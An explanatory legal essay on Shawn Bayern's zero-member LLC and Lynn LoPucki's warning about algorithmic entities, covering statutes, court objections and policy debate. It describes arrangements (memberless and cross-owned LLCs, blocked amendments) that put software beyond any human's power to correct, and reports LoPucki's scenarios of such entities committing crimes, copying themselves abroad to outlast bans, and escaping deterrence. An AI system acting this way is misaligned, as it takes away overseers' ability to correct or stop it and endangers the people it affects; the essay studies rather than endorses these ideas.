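# Shawn Bayern's zero-member LLC and Lynn LoPucki's warning about algorithmic entities

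## Legal persons, LLCs and Bayern's four steps

Under American law, a company can own a house, sign a contract or file a lawsuit, but a computer program cannot. A company's founders have wide freedom to decide how it will act. They can agree in writing, for instance, that it will buy whichever house a certain program selects. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University with a degree in computer science, has argued since 2014 that this freedom allows the founders to leave altogether, so that the company has no human owner and holds property and makes contracts according to a program's output. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted that software can control companies and argued in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this is a grave danger that governments are badly placed to stop.

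Lawyers use the term legal person for anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, including humans and companies. In American politics, the term has taken on a broader meaning through disputes over whether corporations have rights to free speech or religious liberty, but Bayern leaves those rights aside. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) defines a legal person as anything to which the law can ascribe a right, a duty or a power, using terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Under this minimal definition, legal persons need not all have the same capacities. For example, two corporations can merge but cannot marry.

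Software falls outside even this thin category. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American agency law that courts often follow, classifies programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". When a program malfunctions, the person using it is responsible for the result, as with any other faulty tool.

Bayern's proposal uses the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, may be humans or other legal entities, and they do not owe the company's debts merely because they own it. LLCs became popular after 1988, when the US tax authority ruled that a Wyoming LLC would be taxed as a partnership even though its owners were protected from its debts as a corporation's owners are. Every state now has an LLC statute. These statutes leave most decisions about how the company runs, including who or what decides for it, to a private contract called the operating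 agreement. Corporation law is less flexible. The model act for corporations calls for human directors. Shareholders may agree to do without a board, but they cannot agree to do without shareholders, as Bayern pointed out in a 2015 article, *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*.

### Software with its own money

Bayern got part of the idea from a colleague's pay raise. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), he recalls that the colleague didn't know his own salary and was due a raise through a bulk computer process. The new salary was binding even though possibly no human being knew what it was.

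Bayern first published the argument in an April 2014 essay, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, which starts with money. Programs had moved large sums for years, especially in automated trading, but always through accounts in the name of a person or company, because banks have to verify their customers. Bitcoin removed that obstacle because anyone or anything with the right cryptographic key can spend the coins. A program can therefore take payment from customers and pay its own suppliers without a bank, and could become what Bayern called "independently wealthy".

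Bayern's example is a network of vending machines run by software. People have to install the machines and keep them full, but the software can buy this labor just as it buys disk space. It offers a payment in bitcoin for stocking a machine, checks that the job is complete and then pays. Bayern gave a few reasons why someone might build such a business and give up the profit. Some programmers would do it for the technical challenge. Some customers might help fund a new service that can charge less because it has no owner to enrich, much as people already shop at cooperatives and save with mutual funds.

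If the program breaks a supply contract, or a delivery drone it controls hits somebody's car, the victim may be able to sue the designer for negligence, provided the designer can be found. Bayern thought a responsible designer would want a more orderly arrangement, in which a legal entity could hold the money, answer lawsuits and pay judgments. For this he proposed the zero-member LLC, an LLC whose last member has left and which is governed only by its operating agreement.

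The idea of a company without owners predates Bayern's work. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who pictured the modern corporation as "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence", imagined one that buys back all its own shares and so has no owners but is still a corporation. German lawyers have debated memberless companies since an article by Max Hachenburg in 1915. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017) that, under the prevailing German opinion, they are allowed only for a transitional period before dissolution. Bayern added the claim that some American statutes already allow permanently memberless companies, and gave a practical reason for wanting one.

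### The four steps

Bayern and colleagues use an online storage service as one of their examples. Customers pay a program to store their files. The program rents space from large providers such as Amazon or Oracle, pays their bills, tracks where each file is stored and returns files on request. The founder wants the service to run indefinitely without a human in charge.

First, the founder files the usual paperwork with a state and becomes the sole member of a new LLC. Nobody disputes that this is possible today, but Bayern cites commentators from 1938 and 1953 who doubted that legislatures had meant to allow one-person companies. Such companies came in through what people then regarded as a loophole.

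Second, the founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines. Legally, this is the most important step. Contracts have always made duties depend on conditions (the seller must deliver if its supplies suffice), and a condition can be the result of a computation. Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), likens such a clause to an if-statement in a program and points out that an electricity meter already produces binding bills with no human reading them. The only requirement is that a court can establish afterwards what the program's state or output was. For the storage broker, the agreement might provide that the company owes a customer storage once the program has accepted the order, and owes a provider its fee once the program has reserved the space.

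The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has suggested that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements than this one, and that the founder can make the terms as definite as necessary. That seems right for a storage broker, which does only a handful of things, but less obviously right for an agreement that leaves every future decision to an open-ended system.

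Third, the founder transfers to the LLC any hardware the program runs on and any intellectual property in the program. Otherwise the founder could still shut down the broker's server or withdraw permission to use its code.

Fourth, the founder leaves the LLC (the statutory term is "dissociates"). This matters because members can amend an operating agreement, and a sole member can do so alone. A founder who stayed could therefore take control away from the program.

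Under the *Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2006), or RULLCA, a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a member can leave at any time by giving the company notice. Unless the operating agreement provides otherwise, a member who leaves before the company has ended does so wrongfully and owes damages for any harm the departure causes. A careful founder would avoid this liability, for example by naming in the agreement a date or event that ends the membership. A founder who leaves loses any say in management but keeps any right to a share of the company's payouts, and holds it as an outsider who had bought it would. A human can therefore still profit from a company with no members, and a founder who wants to prevent this would have to dispose of the payout right as well.

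The storage broker now runs by itself. Sooner or later a customer who has lost some files will sue it, and a defendant that fails to respond can lose by default. The program might follow a formula for hiring a lawyer when court papers arrive. Bayern also suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the company keeps a lawyer on retainer from the start, authorized only to defend it against lawsuits.

### The ninety-day rule

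Whether the fourth step works depends on what the statute does to a company with no members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, counts more than twenty states whose LLC laws are based on RULLCA. Section 701(a)(3) of that act seems to defeat the step, because it dissolves an LLC that has gone 90 consecutive days without a member. But a dissolved LLC continues to exist while it winds up, which means paying its debts and distributing what is left. It can continue only for that purpose, and it terminates when winding up is complete.

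The rule at least shows that the drafters expected companies to lack members for a while. Bayern gives the example of a family LLC in which one parent dies and the other becomes the sole member. When the second parent dies, the children who meet some criterion have thirty days to elect to join. The company may have no members during that time, and nobody would object to this.

Bayern's argument for going past the ninetieth day depends on the 90-day rule being a default rule, which an operating agreement can change, rather than a mandatory one. RULLCA consists mostly of default rules, and section 110(c) lists eleven things an operating agreement may not do. Two of them concern the end of the company. The agreement may not vary a court's power to order dissolution on certain grounds, such as illegality, fraud or oppression, or the duty to wind up after dissolution. The 90-day rule is not on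 the list, so Bayern concludes that it is a default rule and that the founder can extend the period or delete it. The founder has to do this in advance. If the agreement leaves the rule unchanged and the 90 days run out, the mandatory duty to wind up applies and the storage broker must close.

Bayern conceded in 2014 that the omission of the 90-day rule might be an oversight, but the drafters had just gone through the list again. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014) is RULLCA with the amendments of July 2013 (the Commission is the same body under its newer name). Its list, now in section 105(c), has fifteen items, more than before, and still omits the 90-day rule. The official commentary describes the list as containing "the few mandatory provisions of the act". This makes an oversight less likely. But the drafters finished nine months before Bayern's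 essay came out, so the omission does not show that they approved of permanent memberless companies. The commentary also describes the power to vary the act as covering relations among the members and between the members and the company. An opponent could argue that the survival of a company with no members is a different sort of question.

New York's statute more plainly allows an LLC to choose how long it can go without members. The period is 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement".

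### One willing state

States can edit RULLCA when they adopt it, and some may well reject Bayern's reading, but the founder needs only one state that accepts it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts decide questions about a company's internal governance by the law of the place where it was formed, wherever it operates. The US Supreme Court described the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) as the principle that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs. Whether a company must have members seems to be an internal question. The storage broker's founder could therefore live in one state, form the LLC in a second and sell storage in all fifty.

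An LLC that does business in another state ordinarily has to register there as a foreign company. Bayern's 2015 article discusses this requirement briefly. Registration does not change the company's internal affairs, and an LLC that fails to register faces few consequences, apart from being unable to sue in that state's courts until it does.

According to the Uniform Law Commission's commentary, the internal affairs doctrine does not cover whether someone had the power to bind the company to an outsider. That question belongs to agency law, often that of the state where the dealing took place. Courts in a customer's home state could therefore accept that the storage broker exists and still apply their own rules to decide whether a message from the program bound the broker.

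### The limits of the technique

The program never becomes a legal person. After the third step it is, if anything, the company's property. If the company buys a house, the deed is in the LLC's name. Bayern describes the software as "inhabiting" a legal form that already exists. This is consistent with the Restatement's view of programs as tools, since the program is still a tool and the legal person using it is now the LLC.

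The system also doesn't need to be intelligent. A storage broker that follows a fixed price table qualifies as readily as the thinking machines of fiction. Bayern considers this an advantage because courts don't have to settle what intelligence or consciousness is. The same technique could give legal effect to an animal's behaviour, if a court could verify that behaviour.

The company remains subject to the law that governs every other LLC. Customers can sue it, regulators can prohibit what it does, and the state can seek to dissolve it administratively. Bayern's 2014 essay sketched a bargain in which states would openly offer perpetual memberless LLCs in return for a yearly fee, a digital address for court papers and the payment of any judgments. States already ask for most of this, though with a physical address. An LLC shields its members from liability for its debts merely as members,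 but it does not shield anyone from liability for their own wrongs, so a founder who carelessly released a dangerous program could still be sued personally.

A zero-member LLC does lose one ordinary check. RULLCA lets a court dissolve an LLC whose business is essentially unlawful, or whose managers act fraudulently, and no operating agreement can remove that power. But the court acts "on application by a member", and a zero-member LLC has no member to apply, so outside authorities must do all the policing.

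The exchange over Bayern's proposal has run as follows:

- 2014: Bayern's essay on Bitcoin introduces the zero-member LLC.
- 2015: Bayern's longer article sets out the four steps, with a variant in which two LLCs own each other.
- 2018: LoPucki publishes *Algorithmic Entities*.
- 2019: The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues in the *Nevada Law Journal* that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left, an objection Scherer first raised online in 2017. Bayern replies the same year.
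- 2021: Bayern's book *Autonomous Organizations* defends such companies as likely to be useful and unlikely to be dangerous.
- 2026: The model statute is still gaining ground. In March, Guida and Hemmendinger, in *Statement of Patrick Guida and Thomas Hemmendinger to the Rhode Island Senate*, urge a committee there to enact the uniform LLC act.

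## Whether courts would accept a company with no members

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC whose founder left it permanently without members, so the dispute over Bayern's fourth step is about what a judge would do. Matthew Scherer expects a judge to reject such a company. His article *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018, though Bayern dates it to 2019) develops an argument from three 2017 blog posts. Scherer argues that LLC statutes define a company by its members and are written on the assumption that members or managers will run it, so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He adds that if a statute's literal words did allow such a company, courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern quoted and answered the article point by point in 2019.

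### What the definitions prove

The argument that an LLC must by definition have members is strongest in New York, where the statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Bayern points out that the same statutory sentence makes an exception where "the context otherwise requires". Section 701 of the statute also lets some LLCs continue after losing their last member. If a company stopped being an LLC as soon as it lost its last member, there would be no LLCs to which that provision could apply. This seems to answer the definitional argument, but it doesn't settle how long the company may continue.

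Bayern also argues that definitions in general explain terms rather than impose conditions. Since 1953 the Uniform Law Commission has told its drafters to keep substantive provisions out of definitions. That instruction has limited relevance here, because New York's statute is not one of the Commission's, and RULLCA, which is, doesn't mention members in its definition. A marked-up text of Arizona's law that KeytLaw published appears to follow the model wording, and it defines an LLC as "an entity formed under this [act]". In states with that wording, Scherer can't rely on the definition.

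Lawyers have had a similar argument about partnerships. Robert Hillman argued that because the uniform partnership act defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, a partnership must dissolve when the second-to-last partner leaves. Donald Weidner, the Commission's reporter for that act, replied that Hillman was reading too much into the definition, since the act has separate articles on how partnerships break up.

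Scherer argues that RULLCA allows only members and managers to run an LLC. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with no members and no managers counts as member-managed. Bayern is right that a phrase defined this way can't impose a requirement, but a judge might still infer that the drafters assumed every LLC would have a member or manager.

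In 2017 Scherer also treated the New York statute's use of "him or her" for a manager as a strong sign that managers must be human. The later article calls this wording only a "legislative Freudian slip". Even that seems to give it too much weight, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a later article in the Northwestern law review, likewise finds that current law requires corporations to have human managers but lets legal persons manage other kinds of firm.

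### From a temporary gap to a permanent one

Scherer's more moderate claim, made in blog posts, is harder to answer. According to LoPucki's summary in *Algorithmic Entities*, Scherer argued that memberless LLCs can exist, but only briefly.

Bayern's evidence comes largely from "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until somebody needs one. Virginia's statute provides for an LLC that has no members when it begins to exist, and sets no default deadline for replacing a last member who leaves. North Carolina dropped its requirement of "one or more initial members." In Minnesota, the 90-day period starts only after the first member joins. Bayern reads RULLCA as allowing shelf companies too, and quotes a provision for cases where the company "will have no members" when the state files its certificate. But that wording describes the moment of filing, and is compatible with a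 rule that the company comes into being only when someone joins.

These statutes show that American law can recognize an LLC without members. They are weaker evidence that an LLC can remain without members permanently, since shelf companies and family LLCs whose heirs have yet to join are both expected to gain owners. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from one that does business by itself, but asks why a definition that allows a gap of some length should determine the maximum length. That is a fair question, but the answer depends on the provisions that do set a length.

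Under RULLCA, how long an LLC can last without members depends on whether the founder can cancel the 90-day rule in advance. The act lets an operating agreement change any rule that is not on its list of mandatory rules. Scherer suggested that an agreement cannot govern when an LLC must dissolve because the act does not expressly authorize it to, but the act does not require express authorization. Bayern also found direct support in the official comment to the 2013 version of section 701, which describes everything in that section as a default rule except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. The 90-day rule is in that section and is not one of the exceptions. Bayern has much the better case on the text, though a judge who cared more about the drafters' purpose than their words could still doubt that they meant to let an LLC go without members forever.

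Bayern presented New York's adjustable 180-day period as a particularly vivid example, but the rest of the statutory sentence is more restrictive. In the 2013 compilation on Justia, a legal database, an LLC with no members dissolves unless, within that period, the last member's legal representative agrees in writing to continue the company and to admit a new member, who may be the representative or an assignee. The new membership takes effect from the day the old one ended. The New York State Senate publishes the same opening words, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 701* shows no update since September 2014.

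So the 180 days are a deadline for finding a successor, and if one joins, the law treats the gap as if it had never happened. A founder could set the deadline absurdly far away, such as the million years in Bayern's example. This might work for a while, because the New York State Senate's text of section 705 calls for articles of dissolution once the period has expired without the representative's agreement. But the company's survival would then depend on a successor whom nobody expects to arrive, and a judge could reasonably refuse to apply a clause about successors to a founder who wants none. The sentence that sets the deadline also contains the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement". These words more naturally mean that an agreement may take away the representative's chance to save the company, though a defender of Bayern might read them as permission to waive dissolution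 altogether.

Other features of New York law also give a founder who can choose any state little reason to choose New York. According to Counsel Stack's copy of section 203, an LLC must have at least one member when it forms, which rules out shelf companies. SGR Law (2025) reports that a New York appellate court held in 2024, and again in February 2025, that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that has not signed it. The program's authority in Bayern's scheme comes entirely from that agreement, so the founder would have to sign on the company's behalf before leaving. Stradley's *Drawing the Line When Operating Agreements Govern the Relationships* explains that the court contrasted this rule with RULLCA, the model act, under which the agreement binds the company whether or not it has assented.

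The two also disagree about what dissolution does. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision on a dissolved corporation's "utter extinction and obliteration" as a body that can sue. Bayern replies that New York's highest court reversed that decision the next year, holding that such a company can still defend its right to exist. Modern statutes go further and let a dissolved LLC bring and defend lawsuits while it winds up. Winding up can take years, and people who are not members can carry it out. Bayern adds that an algorithm could direct the process. All of this is correct as law, but it helps the founder little, because a storage broker that is winding up can collect its debts and return its customers' files but can't go on selling storage indefinitely.

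### The robot's house

Scherer's absurdity argument doesn't depend on the details of any statute. Bayern agrees that courts should avoid a literal reading that leads to bad results, but thinks they would need a better reason than novelty. He also thinks the question would reach courts only after the company had been doing business for some time.

In his example, an LLC run by an artificially intelligent robot buys a house for $350,000. The company does not have to show the seller its operating agreement. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. The seller or the neighbors then sue, asking the court to hold that the founder's departure dissolved the company.

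The seller has received the full price. To undo the sale, the seller would have to return $350,000 for a house worth $40,000 more. That difference gives the seller a good reason to sue, but it is a poor reason for a court to undo the sale. The neighbors have lost nothing that the law protects, and they can't easily ask for dissolution. Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 702*, like RULLCA, allows only members to request it. The state might have its own grounds to act against the company, as it might against any LLC.

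If the state succeeded, the people winding up the company would sell the house and pay any creditors. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 703*, they would then distribute whatever remained to the members, but this company has no members. The founder might claim the money through a leftover right to payouts. If the founder has given that right away, it is not obvious who should get the money. In any case, neither the seller nor the neighbors would receive anything, and the original sale would stand. Bayern suggests that a court would be even more reluctant to interfere with an online storage broker that had already completed millions of transactions.

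The example is a little too convenient, because everyone in it has been paid. Whether the company still exists could also come up as a defense. If the robot's company rents out the house and sues a tenant for unpaid rent, the tenant can argue that the landlord no longer exists, and wouldn't need standing to sue because the company brought the case. The tenant would probably still owe the rent, since even a dissolved company can collect what it is owed. But the judge might find that the company had dissolved, which would make it much harder for the company to do new business. A seller who discovered the arrangement before handing over the house would also have a more sympathetic case than one who discovered it eight months afterwards.

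Bayern sees little absurd in a memberless company run by software, since some statutes already allow companies without members and companies already let software accept orders and raise salaries. He imagines a memberless organization that awards grants to anyone who produces a formally verifiable mathematical proof, with software checking the proofs. Its founders might have good reasons to keep the decisions out of their own hands. The example shows that a company can serve human purposes without human members, though not that every such company would. Bayern acknowledges worries about fraud and about founders who control property long after they are gone, but considers them reasons to regulate the abuse, not to deny that the company exists. He also argues that the idea can't be absurd when scholars have debated legal personhood for software for decades. This argument is weak, because scholars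 debate many things that no legislature meant to enact.

### Two ways around the objection

Bayern has two fallbacks in case courts insist on members. He first described the cross-owned pair in a footnote to his 2015 article, and it works as follows:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
2. Each company adopts an operating agreement that puts an algorithm in control.
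3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder leaves both.

Each company is now the other's only member. The 90-day period never starts and no definition is in doubt, yet no human owns either company. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki calls Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members "questionable" under both the New York and uniform acts, but accepts that the pair, which he calls a "dyad", works under both. His own argument can therefore proceed even if Scherer is right about zero-member companies.

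Circular ownership has long been suspect in corporate law because directors could use it to keep themselves in power. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a corporation vote its own shares, or vote them through another corporation that it controls. LLC statutes typically contain no such ban, and Bayern adds that neither company in the pair needs to vote anyway. A court could still look past the arrangement's form and object that nobody is behind it. But the wording of the statute wouldn't support that objection, and the court would need a way to distinguish the pair from the many ordinary companies owned by other companies.

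The pair differs slightly from a zero-member LLC, however. A sole member can normally amend an LLC's operating agreement, so A could rewrite B's and B could rewrite A's. If software runs both, it could in effect change its own rules unless the founder had prevented this.

The other fallback keeps human members but leaves them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 widely scattered members, chosen largely at random, who each accept a nominal sum to join. Under the operating agreement, any new business decision or amendment needs 990 of them to take part and agree. The founder also pays 20 members to promise to vote no every time, though 11 reliable opponents would be enough. That leaves at most 980 possible votes in favor, too few to stop the algorithm.

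Bayern doesn't think anyone would need to go that far. Four people who like the project could stay on as members, require unanimity to interfere with the algorithm, and promise one another not to interfere or seek dissolution. Even a company with a single member could adopt an amendment procedure almost impossible to satisfy, because RULLCA lets an agreement make amendments depend on an outsider's approval or some other condition. Bayern considers a company fragile when its only member can change the agreement at will.

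Courts already enforce supermajority rules, and they rarely dissolve a company because its members are deadlocked. In 2009 a Delaware judge described judicial dissolution as a remedy the court "grants sparingly". In 2010 a New York appellate court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only when the company cannot operate under its agreement to achieve its purpose. Deadlock would therefore not justify dissolving a company that an algorithm is running as planned. But the members are real people, and RULLCA lets them ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression, whatever the agreement provides. This version is the hardest to challenge in court, but it leaves humans with more power over the company than the other two do. Bayern adds that operating agreements are private, so outsiders might never learn that a company was using any of these arrangements.

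### Whether such a company can have agents

A company without human members still needs people to act for it. The storage broker's lawyer would be its agent, and in American law only a person can have an agent. Dalton Powell, then a law student at Duke, took up this problem in 2020 in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. He explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency defines a person as an individual, a government, or an organization or other entity with the "legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations". The definition excludes mere instruments. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a dog that has learned to fetch beer from a liquor store where its owner has an account is not the owner's agent. A computer program is not an agent either, although the Restatement limits this view to the "present".

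Powell concludes that the status of an algorithmic entity is undetermined. It has the legal form of a person, but someone who ignored the form could call it a program "masquerading as a legal person". He argues that courts should recognize the system itself as a person because it is autonomous, or at least recognize the LLC it controls.

Powell's more modest proposal seems right, provided that the LLC validly exists. As he notes, under the Restatement an organization's capacity depends on the law that created it, which here is the LLC statute. Agency law therefore adds no obstacle for Bayern, but it can't save a company that the statute has dissolved. Powell also observes that the cross-owned pair would work in a state that requires members, where the zero-member version might not. Bayern's technique doesn't depend on the contestable moral claims behind Powell's broader proposal, such as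 the claim that machines will probably behave more ethically than humans.

Despite Scherer's criticism, Bayern's *In the Company of Robots* (2021) repeats that the zero-member technique "works under existing law". Other writers have been more cautious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that state laws denying personhood to AI systems do not settle whether something other than a person can run a corporation. It suggests that evidence may come soon, from someone who tries to set up such a corporation.

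## LoPucki's case that software-run companies are dangerous

LoPucki accepts that software can control a company and sees this as the problem. *Algorithmic Entities* is about legal entities in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. A human may have written the algorithm, as long as no human can still change it. Bayern's storage broker would qualify, whether its founder used a zero-member LLC or a pair of LLCs that own each other. LoPucki argues that such a company is more dangerous than a program on its own or one that helps a company run by humans. He therefore opposes allowing even experiments with one.

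### What a company gives a program

A program can already do great harm without a company. Ransomware, for example, encrypts people's files and demands payment to unlock them, and it can collect the payment in bitcoin without any legal identity. But LoPucki points out that the program can't use the money to lease an office, open a bank account, sue a supplier or have goods shipped from Amazon.

A program could pretend to be a human, but that requires fraud, the deception could be discovered at any time, and business partners eventually expect to meet the person. Using a company avoids these problems, because forming one is legal and nobody finds it odd when a company sends different people to different meetings. LoPucki therefore expects criminal programs to use companies as human criminals do, to launder money.

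A company also has rights that Bayern leaves out of his definition of a legal person. LoPucki lists protection from unreasonable searches, equal protection of the laws, free speech and the right to spend money on political campaigns, which the Supreme Court upheld for corporations in *Citizens United* (2010). LoPucki is right to count them, because a founder who puts a program in charge of a company gives it the use of all the company's rights, though Bayern can reasonably set them aside when explaining how software might buy a house. The program could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them; Bayern himself compared legal personhood to fire, which anyone who has it can pass on.

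The identity also helps the program's victims. Bayern wanted a company around the software partly so that an injured person would have somebody to sue. If a ransomware program acquires a lease and a bank account, a court can seize them. How much this helps depends on whether officials can tell what kind of company they are dealing with, and LoPucki doubts they can.

### Why anyone would build one

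LoPucki gives five motives for creating an algorithmic entity. The founder might want to finance or commit terrorism, to benefit someone (for example, by paying them or posting good reviews of their products), to have a lasting effect on the world, to satisfy curiosity, or to avoid liability for what the program does. He thinks these motives make it certain that people will launch such companies once they have the technology. Curiosity alone may be enough, since people have spent time and money on computer viruses that earned them nothing.

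Escaping liability is a more doubtful motive for founding an algorithmic entity. If a founder tells a program only to maximize profit and it then arranges a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended the crime, but LoPucki acknowledges that they could still bring a lesser charge of recklessly launching the program. He also cites a German statute under which shareholders can owe their company damages if they deliberately, or through gross negligence, let it be run by someone who may not legally be a director. An LLC also does not protect its founder from a negligence claim over a carelessly designed program.

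Cost was an obstacle to software-run companies in 2018, but LoPucki expected computer prices to fall. He estimated that a simple business could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars, while a machine able to run a modified copy of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would cost $500,000 to $1 million.

### The willing collaborator

Bayern had already answered part of this argument in his 2015 article. In passages that *Algorithmic Entities* quotes, he saw "few systematic downsides" to memberless companies, because software can already do a great deal legally "with a single willing collaborator". A human who owns an ordinary LLC can sign whatever contracts a program proposes. Bayern therefore favored letting people experiment. He thought waiting for legislation would be too slow, and refusing to recognize such companies at all would be too restrictive.

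LoPucki restates the argument fairly. Companies already own most AI programs, as IBM owns Watson, and the people who run those companies can give a program as much control as they like. If they give up all control, their company is indistinguishable from an algorithmic entity. He then gives three reasons why removing the humans still makes matters worse.

LoPucki's first reason is that software can be ruthless. A program lacks sympathy unless somebody builds it in, so it may consider actions that almost any human controller would refuse to take. This is a good answer to Bayern's comparison if the human collaborator pays attention, but the comparison holds if the collaborator signs everything unread, because their conscience then makes no difference.

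The second is that nobody can deter an algorithmic entity. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can also apply pressure, but an algorithmic entity risks only the resources it spends. Even a collaborator who signs documents without reading them can go to prison for it, and so has a reason to check them.

This is LoPucki's best answer to Bayern, but he takes it too far. He says an algorithmic entity cannot be deterred from its goals, as distinct from particular means of achieving them, but most law is concerned with means. A storage broker can be left to pursue revenue as long as it doesn't commit fraud, and a program that counts fines and seizures as costs might respond to them. An algorithmic entity also needs people for its physical work, and they can be punished. To arrange killings, for example, it would have to hire killers, who could go to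 prison.

### Ten copies of one company

LoPucki's third reason is that programs are easy to copy. He writes that forming a new company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as seventy dollars, although the one-hour service he cites, Delaware's, costs $1,000. A founder who wants to copy a human-run company must either find another trustworthy person to run the copy or run both companies. If one person runs both, a court has grounds to disregard the separation between the companies.

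An algorithmic entity could set up a copy of itself abroad and dissolve the original. If a court seized the assets of one copy and a state revoked the charter of another, a third could carry on. Copies might also cooperate without making an agreement, because each could predict the others by examining its own code. That prediction is less reliable for programs that learn from different customers or choose outputs at random, as language models often do.

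LoPucki illustrates the advantage of having copies in several jurisdictions with an example in which ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on algorithmic entities, and each is 90% likely to adopt it. A company with a copy in all ten has a 10% chance of surviving in each, so an average of one copy survives (10 × 0.1). If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that every jurisdiction adopts the ban is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At least one copy therefore has about a 65% chance of surviving, compared with 10% for a company in a single jurisdiction.

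The 65% figure depends on the governments deciding independently. If all ten made the same decision, the expected number still allowing the companies would be one, but there would be a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of ten. If each ban instead made it more profitable for another government to welcome the companies, the chance of at least one allowing them would be higher than 65%. The chance also rises with the number of jurisdictions, and is above 99% for fifty independent decisions at the same odds.

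A surviving copy may not be worth much, however. It keeps its own charter and money, but it doesn't recover what courts took from the others, and it still has to obey the law wherever it does business. A court might also treat ten companies run by copies of one program as it would treat ten run by one person, though it would first have to establish that the programs were the same, which could be difficult. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge, and that even today a "single" agent is often several instances of more than one model.

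### Whether crime would come first

LoPucki predicts that algorithmic entities will "prosper first and most" in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, because they have the greatest advantage over human-run companies there. They have no bodies to arrest and no fear of death or capture. One of his examples is an assassination brokerage, which would match killers with customers and launder its fees through layers of companies. The idea comes from a 2015 magazine essay about what Bitcoin enthusiasts imagined.

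LoPucki argues from incentives, and *Algorithmic Entities* offers no measurements to support the argument. LoPucki does cite a survey in which 31% of 170 AI experts expected human-level AI to turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity, but the survey concerned AI in general and is weak evidence about companies. We also can't infer what founders will want from what algorithmic entities would be relatively good at. A criminal who wants money has good reasons to stay in control, and can already hide behind an anonymous company while doing so. The prediction is more convincing for a founder who wants destruction and doesn't care about keeping the proceeds.

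### What such companies might be good for

In his 2021 book, *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern argues that the main benefit of software-run companies is that founders can make a legally enforceable commitment not to interfere with a program once it is running. A philanthropist could have a program award grants, as in the example of the mathematical proofs, to avoid relying on future employees who might be corrupt or incompetent. Companies in one industry could set up a neutral body to certify the reliability of cloud-computing services. A startup that asks the public for volunteer work could promise not to take over the project later. Bayern also imagines a city that lets noise meters and speed cameras determine fines, and a publisher that licenses its authors' work through an independent program.

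People have long tried to do something similar with trusts. Bayern describes a trust as an algorithm that its drafter hopes humans will carry out. LoPucki partly agrees about charities, since existing ones often ignore their donors' instructions and an algorithmic one might be more trustworthy. But he adds that the dead could use the same device to manipulate their descendants in ways the law doesn't permit, or to promote their racial prejudices.

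Bayern concedes that somebody could hack or abuse the program, or that it could become outdated, but suggests that a donor might prefer those risks to the risks of employing people. That is reasonable when only the donor's money is at stake, but less reassuring for outsiders, who had no part in the decision and could be harmed by a program that nobody can correct. Several of Bayern's examples would also work if a human kept the power to shut the program down in an emergency, so they support giving algorithms binding legal effect more strongly than they support removing every human.

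Bayern addresses the fear of AI itself only briefly, remarking that a malicious AI is unlikely to take over the world "by buying houses" and that he can think of worse things than automating landlords. This doesn't answer LoPucki's concern that companies would give programs access to banks, hired workers and politics.

Bayern has continued to write on the subject. A July notice from Florida State University College of Law, *Professor Shawn Bayern* (2026), announces his article "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law" in the journal *Laws*. *Shawn Bayern CV* (Bayern, 2026) lists the article among his shorter works and also lists a forthcoming chapter on superintelligence and private law.

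Carla Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, considers what rights such a company should have. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) returns to Dan-Cohen's imaginary Personless Corporation, an ownerless company that also fires its employees and hands management to computers. The company keeps making widgets, supporting friendly politicians and giving to local charities, and its legal status hardly changes. Reyes argues that blockchains and machine learning have made something close to this company possible.

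She criticizes scholars of AI personhood for writing either about a general AI that nobody had yet built or about narrow AI as though every system were alike. She thinks a system's legal treatment should depend on what it does and the setting in which it operates. Her approach suggests a middle course between Bayern and LoPucki. A legislature might, for instance, let a storage broker make contracts and defend lawsuits but not fund election campaigns. Constitutional rulings on corporate speech could make that distinction hard to maintain.

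### Trials of software running a business

Both Bayern and LoPucki assume that software can run a business. Researchers have tested this since 2025, first in simulations. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson's Vending-Bench put a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine for roughly two thousand messages. According to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), this test exposed failures of long-term coherence. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent.

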